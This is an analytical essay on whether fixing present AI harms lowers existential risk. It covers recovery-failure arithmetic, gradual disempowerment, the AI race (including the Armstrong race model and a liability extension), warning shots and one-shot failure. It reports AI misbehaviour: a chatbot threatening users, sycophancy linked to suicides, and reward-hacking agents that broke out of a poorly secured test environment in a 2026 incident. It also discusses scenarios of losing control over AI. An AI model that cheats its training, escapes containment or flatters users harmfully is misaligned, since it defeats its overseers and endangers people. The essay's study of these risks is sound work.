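| Invented case | Yearly chance of a shock | Chance that recovery fails | Yearly existential risk | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms weaken recovery | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 9.5% |
| Present harms no longer weaken recovery | 2% | 6% | 0.12% | 5.8% |
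| Shocks also become rarer | 1.5% | 6% | 0.09% | 4.4% |

The second case has as many shocks as the first, but the existential risk over 50 years is more than a third lower. The third case adds the possibility that present harms also cause some of the shocks, for instance by raising tension between nuclear powers.

Solving present harms lowers the total risk less if there are dangers that even a stronger society would not survive. For example, if there is also a 0.2% yearly chance of a sudden loss of control over AI, and solving present harms does nothing about it, the total risk over 50 years falls from about 18% to about 15%.

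A single law would do much less, because the drop from 10% to 6% assumes that governments have dealt with every present harm that weakens recovery. If a law on companion chatbots lowered *r* from 10% to 9.99%, it would prevent an existential catastrophe in about one in 11,000 such 50-year periods. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might still think this worthwhile, but it would be hard to show that the law had this effect.

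Nobody knows the real value of *r*, and it can't be estimated from history because no worldwide society has ever failed to recover from a shock. The example also keeps *r* constant, but under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis it would rise as harms built up.

### Whether a grave harm is an existential one

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

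The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the world would fail to recover. Her reply is stronger if it focuses on outside help. When one civilisation collapsed in the past, others kept their skills and institutions, but a collapse that reached every country at once would leave nobody with those intact to help the rest recover.

Even so, people live in very different places and conditions, and some would probably adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that recovery would not have to bring back today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable human future. It also argues that each step towards an existential outcome needs its own argument. Evidence that deepfakes reduce trust does not show that low trust would turn a long blackout into a permanent collapse. The argument for that last step is currently much weaker than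 the argument that AI can make a crisis worse. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading of her hypothesis, as a claim about catastrophic risk, which is easier to defend.

### Losing influence without a collapse

People could also lose their future without any sudden shock. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice matter, but so does the need for human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, because an ideology that ruined its followers would eventually have none left.

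If AI does the work more cheaply, these constraints weaken. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenues and can give less attention to their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. People might remain rich while having less and less say over what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy.

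Repairing one institution can put more strain on another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely on the government for income, while the government no longer needs their taxes.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, so the early stages may not involve fully autonomous AI. If these teams are more efficient, competition could spread their way of working even if their output reflects human values less well.

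Gradual disempowerment gives only limited support to the claim that solving present harms reduces existential risk, because it doesn't require AI to malfunction and may even go faster if AI works well. An employer who wouldn't let biased software choose staff might hand over the whole decision once the bias was gone. Rules that keep people in charge of important decisions would help more directly, but Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more money such limits cost, the stronger the incentive to evade them, and a country that adopts them alone may lose ground to those that don't.

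Handing over decisions is also different from losing power permanently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But it is hard to know when delegation has gone too far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses may be too subtle to detect in time, and says the concept still needs a formal definition.

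Some people doubt that the outcome would be bad. In a forum discussion that Kulveit (2025) opened about the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view, since few people regret that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution. But the aristocracy lost its power to other people, so the comparison works only for someone who is content for power to pass from humans to AI systems.

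In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He says their accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, when in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss why resistance might fail. Yet neither account shows that attempts at correction would keep failing for decades. But Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke major social conflict, which might be the kind of shock that a weakened society handles badly.

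### Which present harms could contribute

A present harm could plausibly contribute to an existential catastrophe by making a grave shock more likely, helping the shock spread, or removing something people would need to recover. It could also contribute by making a bad government impossible to replace.

Damage to shared information meets this test, because people can't act together in an emergency if they disagree about whether there is one. Weak security does too, since an intruder who can shut down a power grid can cause the shock and hinder the recovery. Concentrated power and mass surveillance matter mainly because they could take away the means of correcting mistakes.

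Economic harm is a less direct route to catastrophe. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could fuel polarisation, which could then set off larger failures. This is possible, but governments would have many opportunities to intervene. Fraud is a borderline case. A single voice-cloning scam robs one family, but if such scams became common enough, people could no longer trust a phone call from someone they know, and in a crisis they might have little else to rely on.

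Sexual deepfakes, wrongful decisions about benefits and chatbots that worsen a mental crisis hardly meet the test, however badly they hurt their victims. Kasirzadeh acknowledges in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications. The argument that these harms could lead to extinction by eroding trust can't help a government choose between harms, because almost any harm erodes trust in something. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that everyday conversations with AI could do damage that builds up through repetition, though it presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence. A legislature that wanted to lower existential risk by addressing present harms would do better to start with the security of power grids and the reliability of public information than with companion chatbots.

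## The case that the race is the cause and must be addressed first

A government that secured its power grids and kept public information reliable would be fixing one kind of damage at a time. According to the root-cause argument, new damage would keep appearing because companies and states would still be racing to build more powerful AI.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, made this argument on Sam Harris's podcast in April 2026. He called "the arms race dynamic" the only story about AI that matters and used it to explain four different problems (The Singju Post, 2026, transcript). In his account, AI companies take copyrighted work and ignore the lawsuits because they are racing. Chatbots contribute to delusions and teenage suicides because their makers compete to make users emotionally dependent. Companies automate jobs because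 each expects to lose to a rival that does, and states pursue military AI for a similar reason. He also thinks the race makes it likely that people will lose control of AI, because developers would have to go slowly to learn how to control it.

The argument claims that the race causes both present harms and existential risk, and that it must therefore be addressed first. Someone can accept the first claim but reject the second. For example, paying delivery drivers by the parcel gives them a reason to speed, but speed cameras can slow them down without any change to their pay.

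### From incentives to outcomes

In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) distinguishes what a technology makes possible from what its makers' incentives make probable. Social media made it possible for anyone to speak in public and keep in touch with friends. But the platforms sold advertising, so they earned more the longer people stayed. Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that people have limited attention and that companies that depend on advertising always want more of it.

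The Center for Humane Technology's *Technology is Downgrading Humanity* treats addiction, polarisation and teenage depression as parts of one system whose underlying cause is the race for attention. It reports that each word that was both moral and emotional raised the rate at which people shared a tweet by 17%. It also reports that in 2018, if a teenage girl started with a dieting video, YouTube's algorithm recommended videos about anorexia next, because these held attention better.

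AI developers have an even stronger incentive to be first. Aza Raskin, the Center's other co-founder, points out in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can help make better versions of itself. The first company or state to build a powerful enough system might therefore gain a lead that nobody else could close. Lawsuits and job losses are nothing compared with that prize, according to Harris, and developers who worry about the danger tell themselves that someone else will build the system if they don't.

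On the podcast, Harris gives another reason why the competitors might not stop. In a nuclear standoff, each side knows that the other doesn't want everyone to die, but he suspects that some AI leaders have already accepted that outcome and would at least like to be the person who built what replaced us. This is speculation about what a few people privately want, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Competitors who want humanity to survive could still race if each thought the others would go ahead anyway.

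Harris says that everything he and his colleagues predicted about social media came true. That is hard to check because the predictions were broad, and researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage anxiety social media caused. His method also has a limit, since knowing what companies wanted did not help him predict how fast they would get it. By his account, he was frustrated that people at a conference around 2015 were worrying about advanced AI, because he thought the technology was nowhere near dangerous, a view he now says was wrong.

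The comparison with social media is also better evidence that the profit motive causes harm than that a race does. A platform with no rivals would still sell more advertising if its users stayed longer. Competition may push a company further, but ending it would leave the profit motive in place. If most of the damage comes from the business model, ending the race would prevent less of it than Harris suggests.

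Sam Harris raised the usual objection, that America can't be careful if China might build powerful AI first. Tristan Harris replied that America beat China to social media, but governed it badly and damaged itself. He thinks countries are competing to govern powerful technology well, and that nobody gains from winning a race to build something nobody can control. This argument is persuasive if the winner would lose control of the system, but much less so to a government that expects to keep control, because it would see a rival's victory as the main danger.

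### Why repairing one harm at a time might fail

In their early 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin set out three rules of technology. A new technology creates new responsibilities, as mass-produced cameras created a need for a right to privacy. If the technology gives people power, it starts a race. If nobody coordinates the competitors, the race ends in tragedy, because no competitor can stop it alone. Raskin compared solving social media's problems separately to "playing whack-a-mole", because their underlying cause would keep producing more.

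Suppose a legislature bans companion chatbots from saying "I love you" to users. A company that needs to keep its users could instead have the chatbot message them when they are away, or act hurt when they say goodbye. The ban would cover neither tactic, and both would have much the same effect. Harris thinks something similar has already happened on a larger scale. Social media platforms competed for attention, whereas chatbot companies compete for attachment, so a law against endless scrolling would do nothing about chatbots.

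Some rules fail because they barely affect what attracts people to the product. Harris supports requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but he points to the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The app displayed a small notice that everything the chatbot wrote was made up, but Harris believes the conversation was so persuasive that the notice made no difference.

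Rules may also arrive too late. In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, Harris (2024) writes that governments have struggled to regulate new technologies since the railway and the telegraph, partly because officials don't understand the technologies and partly because companies work hard to avoid oversight. By the time a chatbot law took effect, companies might be selling a product the law's drafters had never seen. People also come to depend on the old product, which makes it harder to regulate. Harris and Raskin argued in 2023 that social media had already become harder to regulate in this way, because campaigns, news and teenagers' social lives all depended on it.

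A company that takes care when its rivals don't may lose customers to them. This makes executives feel powerless. Harris describes meeting an executive coach to the leaders of a major AI company. The coach told him that the leaders agree with him about the danger but ask what they could do. The story is second-hand, but it fits what Harris heard in 2023, when people in the AI labs told him that governments had to create guardrails, and officials in Washington told him that they couldn't act until the public demanded it.

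How serious these problems are depends on the type of rule. Companies can easily get around a ban on one feature by replacing it, but a general duty not to harm users in foreseeable ways is harder to avoid because it also covers the replacement. A general duty can also apply to products that didn't exist when the legislature passed it. A company that takes care voluntarily may lose business, but a law that binds every company in the same market removes most of that disadvantage. Such a law would change the race for users, even if legislators were thinking only about teenagers.

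The argument is stronger for the race to build the most capable model, because no law on companion chatbots reduces the reward for winning that race. Such a law could even make a company more eager to win, if it expected winning to make up for the profits it had lost on chatbots.

### How a race can make a disaster likely

Armstrong and colleagues model a race between *n* teams, each with an ability and a safety level *s*. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Abilities range from 0 to μ, so when μ is high, ability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

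Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's ability, and one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The difference between winning and letting a rival win is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and stops when

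*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

Suppose two hostile teams, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. The team gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 from the better odds and loses 0.01 × ½ = 0.005 from the added risk, so it makes the cut. The other team reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster has risen from 20% to 50%, and each team's chance of winning is still ½.

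More teams make this worse because each one is less likely to win. With five teams, the same 0.01 cut in safety lowers a team's expected payoff by only 0.002, because the team has only a one-in-five chance of winning, but the gain is as large as before. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to 0.2.

Information can also raise the danger. Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leading team is 0.4 ahead of the second. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could win by dropping just below 0.3. With enmity at 1 it would do so, because it prefers a 30% chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to go down to 0.4, where the second team could catch up only by taking no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is then 60%. If the gap were only 0.1, it would be 90%. In general, the leader's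 safety is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster when μ is at least *e* is

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>).

If each team knows only its own ability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams then take the most risk. While μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the chance of disaster is

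1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)),

and above that it is (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>).

These are the results when *e* = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities has to choose a safety level for the average case, where, with two teams and μ = 2, it doesn't benefit from reducing safety. But a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows that it would benefit.

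Adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters far more than cutting corners, only very weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The finding about information complicates the capacity argument, because many proposals for governing present harms require developers to publish what their models can do. In the race model, publishing this information could make a disaster more likely by showing competitors how close they are to each other. But the finding is about abilities, and publishing developers' precautions might have a different effect.

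Armstrong and colleagues recommend measures that act on the race itself, such as building trust between teams, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They also suggest favouring research paths where cutting corners brings little advantage. This fits the root-cause argument, but the model can't show that the race causes the present harms on Harris's list. It contains no users, no harm short of disaster and no chance to learn from accidents. It also has no government, and in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, a reader proposed adding a regulator. The discussion also raises the possibility that teams need some kinds of safety to make a system work in the real world, which would make cutting corners less attractive. A hospital, for example, might refuse to buy a system that is often unpredictable.

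### Causes that would remain without a race

Brauner and Chan, who helped write the 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, also look for common root causes, but find more than one. They blame competition and weak accountability, as when Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. They also blame a technical problem: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For example, a health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its algorithm estimated need from past spending. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them.

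A company with no competitors could easily have made the same mistake in the health algorithm. The Dutch tax authority, another of their examples, had no competitors and automated its decisions to be more efficient. Ending the race might have given the designers more time to notice these problems, but they would still have needed to know what to measure, and the parents affected by the tax authority's decisions would still have needed a better way to appeal.

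From these shared causes, Brauner and Chan conclude that people should work on present harms and extinction risk together. They expect competition to push companies to release systems sooner, make them more general and let them act with less supervision, until AI controls much of the economy and the armed forces. By then, they argue, its makers must know how to make it do what they intend. They recommend four kinds of measure:

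- public oversight of computing power and data, including monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power and why;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, backed by safety standards that national agencies enforce;
- human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI for very dangerous purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons;
- more money for safety and for research on social effects, and less for making systems smarter.

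Monitoring computing power and auditing laboratories would affect the race between frontier developers if every developer had to comply. Human oversight of a benefits decision would help the applicant but do little about that race. The technical link between the two kinds of harm is also weaker than it first appears. Designers can fix the health algorithm by measuring illness instead of spending, but they can't use that fix to control a system that understands its makers' intentions and pursues something else. Brauner and Chan accept that the two kinds of harm sometimes require different work. Their argument is strongest for measures that don't depend on the type of harm, such as an auditor's right to enter a laboratory.

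### Liability as a way to change the race

Harris supports some laws on present harms. He recommends restricting manipulative AI companions for children and applying product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by unsafe products. He had already argued in 2024 that companies would take safety more seriously only if they faced large financial losses, and that liability "has the power to wire new incentives into the foundation of AI businesses". People who make the capacity argument support some of the same laws because the laws build institutions, whereas Harris supports them because they change companies' financial incentives.

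The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* would treat the riskiest AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, with a duty to take reasonable care over design and warnings. The framework covers both current and long-term harms. Suppose parents sue because a chatbot encouraged their teenage son to harm himself. The court would ask whether the likelihood and seriousness of such harm, at the time the company released the chatbot, outweighed the burden of a safer design and any loss of usefulness. If a cheap change would have prevented most such cases, the company would probably lose. The court could apply the same test to a model that helped someone poison a water supply.

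Catherine Sharkey, writing in Lawfare, sees an advantage in judging the product rather than the developer's practices, which outsiders often can't see. A court can decide that a chatbot should have stopped a conversation without reconstructing the company's internal discussions. But the Center's framework would also presume that a company had acted reasonably if it tested its system, dealt with the risks as far as possible and published the required information. An injured person would then have to prove otherwise. This gives companies a reason to test, but it would also make a company that had produced all the right documents harder to sue.

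In July the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would apply product liability to frontier AI, whether the AI leads a child to suicide or helps a terrorist build a bioweapon. Another of its model bills, on "ultra-hazardous activity", would make frontier developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective, and developers couldn't defend themselves by arguing that it had acted on its own. Companies that only use such models and ordinary software developers wouldn't be liable under this bill.

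Whether liability changes the race depends on how the damages compare with the prize. Armstrong and colleagues left liability out of their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster has to pay a penalty *L*, measured as a fraction of the value of success. If nobody knows anyone's ability, the teams then settle at

*s* = (*L* + μ(1 + *L*)/*n*)/(*e* + *L*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Take the two hostile teams with μ = 1, who had a 50% chance of disaster without liability. A penalty worth 1% of the prize lowers the chance to only 49%. A penalty worth half the prize lowers it to about 17%, and one as large as the whole prize removes it. Harris can therefore consistently say that today's lawsuits are trivial beside the prize and that liability could change companies' incentives, provided that the damages were far larger.

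This makes liability more promising against the race for users than against the race for the most capable model. A companion app may earn little enough that a few large judgments would make a dangerous design unprofitable. A frontier developer that expects to dominate the world economy has far more to gain, and no court can collect more than the company owns. Nobody could sue after an extinction, but liability could still reduce that risk indirectly if developers took precautions against lesser disasters that also worked against the worst ones. Lawfare presents tort law, under which people sue for compensation, as one of several mechanisms, and as worth using partly because a full regulatory regime for frontier AI would probably need federal legislation.

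AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* objects that the fear of lawsuits discourages companies from using AI even where it would make decisions fairer. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether a manager or an algorithm is responsible, so on this view the law shouldn't single out the algorithm. The objection is reasonable against laws that target employers and hospitals, because they might go back to human judgments that are more biased. It is weaker against laws that make only frontier developers liable, though developers could pass the cost on to their customers. Someone who thinks the AI race is the main danger might also welcome slower adoption.

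Harris still puts these laws third. On the podcast, his first priority is for everyone to know that everyone else sees the danger, and his second is international limits, above all on AI that improves itself without human involvement. He describes the Center's own policy proposals as much smaller than the problems he discusses. American liability law could make companies that sell to Americans more careful, but it would have little effect on developers that do no business in the United States and none on foreign governments' military projects.

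## The case that lessons from ordinary harms do not carry over

A court can make a developer pay only after its product has hurt somebody. Safety rules also often follow accidents. After a plane crashes, investigators find out why, and regulators require a change to every similar plane. Some people who worry about extinction think that institutions that work this way can't protect us from it, because nobody would be left to learn from the first accident.

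### Learning without a second try

Bostrom made this argument in 2002. He pointed out that people learned to cope with poisonous food, car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and wars through long experience. These happened many times, so survivors could see what helped. "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", he wrote. People would have to foresee such a risk and accept the costs of preventing it before it had hurt anyone.

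His second, more cautious conclusion was that we "cannot necessarily rely" on institutions, moral norms and security policies that grew out of other risks. This leaves open that some of them will work. He thought people might not take a disaster seriously enough if nobody had ever seen one like it. He also argued that protection from extinction is a global public good, so every country benefits whether or not it pays and has an incentive to leave the cost to others. An agency that protects one country's teenagers from chatbots doesn't face this problem, because the country that pays for the protection also gets the benefit.

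Some existing institutions might even increase the risk of catastrophe. *We're all going to die?* (2026) describes the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who argued that treating existential threats as matters of national security can increase them. For example, a defence ministry that sees a rival's AI as a threat will probably want its own country to develop AI faster, even if both countries would be safer going slowly.

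People have dealt with at least one possible danger of this kind without any practice. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions couldn't release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article cites the case to argue that people who predict an AI catastrophe need better evidence. But the scientists were looking for evidence that the test was safe. By the same standard, AI developers would need to show that a system was safe before they built it, but they have no theory of AI as reliable as the physics Bethe used.

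### Failures that engineers cannot explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, they add that AI developers learn little even from the failures they survive.

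Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with spaceflight. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe. They also knew that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse and that the pressure inside had kept the hatch shut. Six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the Moon did so. By contrast, when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide.

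This is a serious objection to the idea that engineers will learn how to control powerful AI by fixing chatbots. It is weaker against the capacity argument's claims about institutions, because a regulator can act without a full explanation. An aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft before anyone knows why one crashed, and an agency with similar powers over AI could withdraw a model whose behaviour nobody understood.

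Even engineers who understand their work can fail when they can't rehearse the real thing. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. It lost contact after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked during the flight, so fuel vapours built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a valve on the ground, but the first test of everything together is the flight. In the same way, developers can test AI systems that are too weak to overpower anyone, but they can't safely test how a system behaves once it is strong enough to do so.

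Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must succeed on the first "critical" try, when failure would be fatal, with the claim that they can't learn anything useful before it. In a passage quoted by a commenter, Christiano rejects the second claim because he expects researchers to learn a lot about controlling AI from experiments and ordinary trial and error. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that lessons from survivable failures must still hold when failure "kills the observer", even if the transition is gradual. Both points can be true, because researchers may learn a great deal from weaker systems and still be wrong about the first one that can kill them.

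Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warned that a technique that works on present systems but not on more powerful ones could create "a false sense of security". Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to encourage self-harm by having reviewers reward good replies. This works because reviewers can tell good replies from bad ones. If the company later uses the same method on a system that writes plans too complicated for anyone to check, the reviewers will reward plans that merely look good. An auditor who judged the plans the same way would also pass the system, and the company might then be less careful than it would have been without an audit.

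Critch and Krueger think that solutions to present problems could improve existential safety if they generalise, and that fairness and accountability could themselves become matters of survival once AI has much more influence over the world. They treat working out which methods will generalise as an important research problem. In their view, anyone who claims that a present safety measure will help later has to explain why it would still work on a more capable system.

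### Whether a warning would change anything

Trial and error could still help if an AI system caused a frightening but survivable disaster, known as a warning shot. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) argued that governments would waste it. In early 2021 he had told people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, to treat the response to COVID-19 as a "practice-run for AI" by seeking a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more infectious. This should have been far easier than restraining AI. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, and he thought only a handful of researchers wanted the work to continue, whereas a huge industry wants to build AI. By October 2022 he judged that they had achieved "approximately nothing".

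Soares considered the reply that the movement's advisers were young and unknown, and might have much more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. Three years later, he and Yudkowsky wrote that gain-of-function research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it. They thought COVID might even have made a ban harder by turning the subject into a partisan dispute.

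One failure can't show that governments always ignore warnings. In the replies to Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, which might leave a 10% chance of sensible action on AI. Others pointed to the preparations for the Y2K computer bug, the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs (the gases that damage the ozone layer), and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. However, Kaj Sotala recalled another researcher's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, such as chemical weapons, which are of little use in modern war. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent because many states wanted them. But two superpowers had the motive and the power to stop others from getting them, and they never gave up their own.

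Warnings might also influence developers instead of governments. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, hoped mainly that they would change the behaviour of laboratories already concerned about the danger. Another commenter, posting as elifland, multiplied four rough guesses: a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that the plan makes the difference between disaster and a good future. The product, about 0.7%, is so low mainly because of the last guess, which reflects how hard this commenter thinks the underlying problem is. Raising that guess to 50% would give about 7%.

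People might also draw the wrong lesson from the warning. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. So any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system, and it might seem to need a different remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could argue that the world needed better AI quickly to defend itself against the next one.

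*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action:

- it is likely to happen;
- it comes early enough for people to respond;
- it makes a strong impression;
- it is sudden;
- it is unexpected;
- people blame AI for it;
- it turns them against further AI development;
- somebody already has a workable policy to propose.

A pandemic created with AI would make a strong impression, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Military uses of AI would probably lead rival governments to invest more in AI. In a cyberattack that cut off fuel or water, AI's role would be easier to establish, but the likely response would be to buy AI for defence. The public might also get used to attacks that worsened gradually.

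Present harms meet some of these conditions better than a pandemic does. When a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the story is vivid, and people blame the chatbot's maker. But the obvious remedy is a law on companion chatbots, and nothing about the death suggests that a future system could take over the world. The AI break-ins of 2026 are closer to the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so governments' reactions to them are better evidence than the response to COVID.

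Yudkowsky and Soares think warnings can sometimes be useful. After the September 11 attacks, they point out, the American government overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and could use the attacks as an excuse. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if people in government were ready to propose one. This partly supports the capacity argument, since an AI agency could employ such people. But its staff would have to be thinking about superintelligence before the disaster, and years of work on chatbots wouldn't ensure that.

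Practising on AI may also do political harm that practising on something else would avoid. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* suggests that campaigners could learn what works, or at least what doesn't, by trying to ban dangerous virus research. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI might put the industry on its guard, or give one political party a reputation for opposing AI and push the other to defend it.

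### The case that danger will grow slowly

Many people reject the idea of a single fatal test. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. After a capable system is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and hospitals, banks and armies have to change how they work before they can rely on it. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to reorganise their factories.

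If AI spreads this slowly, society can make mistakes while the harm they do is still small. A hospital might first let AI suggest diagnoses for a doctor to check, then handle routine cases, and only years later prescribe drugs. The hospital would find errors at each stage, and regulators could tighten the rules before the next stage began. On this view, lessons from present harms carry over because the later dangers arise from wider use of the same technology.

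Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing costly policies on estimates of the chance of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in 2026, they argue that no validated method produces these estimates. They say a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify it to them, and can't do so with a guess. They concede that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, but they argue that governments can't act on every imagined danger and don't, for example, prepare for an alien invasion.

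*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, applies similar scepticism to the break-in at Hugging Face. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental predictions of doom, say that new risks usually resemble old ones much more than people admit. In their account, the incident can be explained without supposing that the AI agents had any will of their own. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, disabled its usual safeguards and put them in a poorly secured test environment. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. If the writers are right, the remedies are also familiar: better tests, better security and keeping safeguards on.

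The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would be as easy to contain. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of it, since they also think training produces behaviour its designers didn't intend. The incident is also a problem for the argument from slow adoption, because these models broke out during a developer's own tests and no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. A developer can use its most capable system internally, perhaps to build the next one, long before most of the economy has adapted to the previous one.

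The two writers think that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (September 2026) similarly warns of "crisis risks", such as mass hacking, that could kill people but not end civilisation. If these sceptics are right, society will always survive to try again. But a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would be a terrible way to learn, so people would still need to prevent such a disaster without having seen one.

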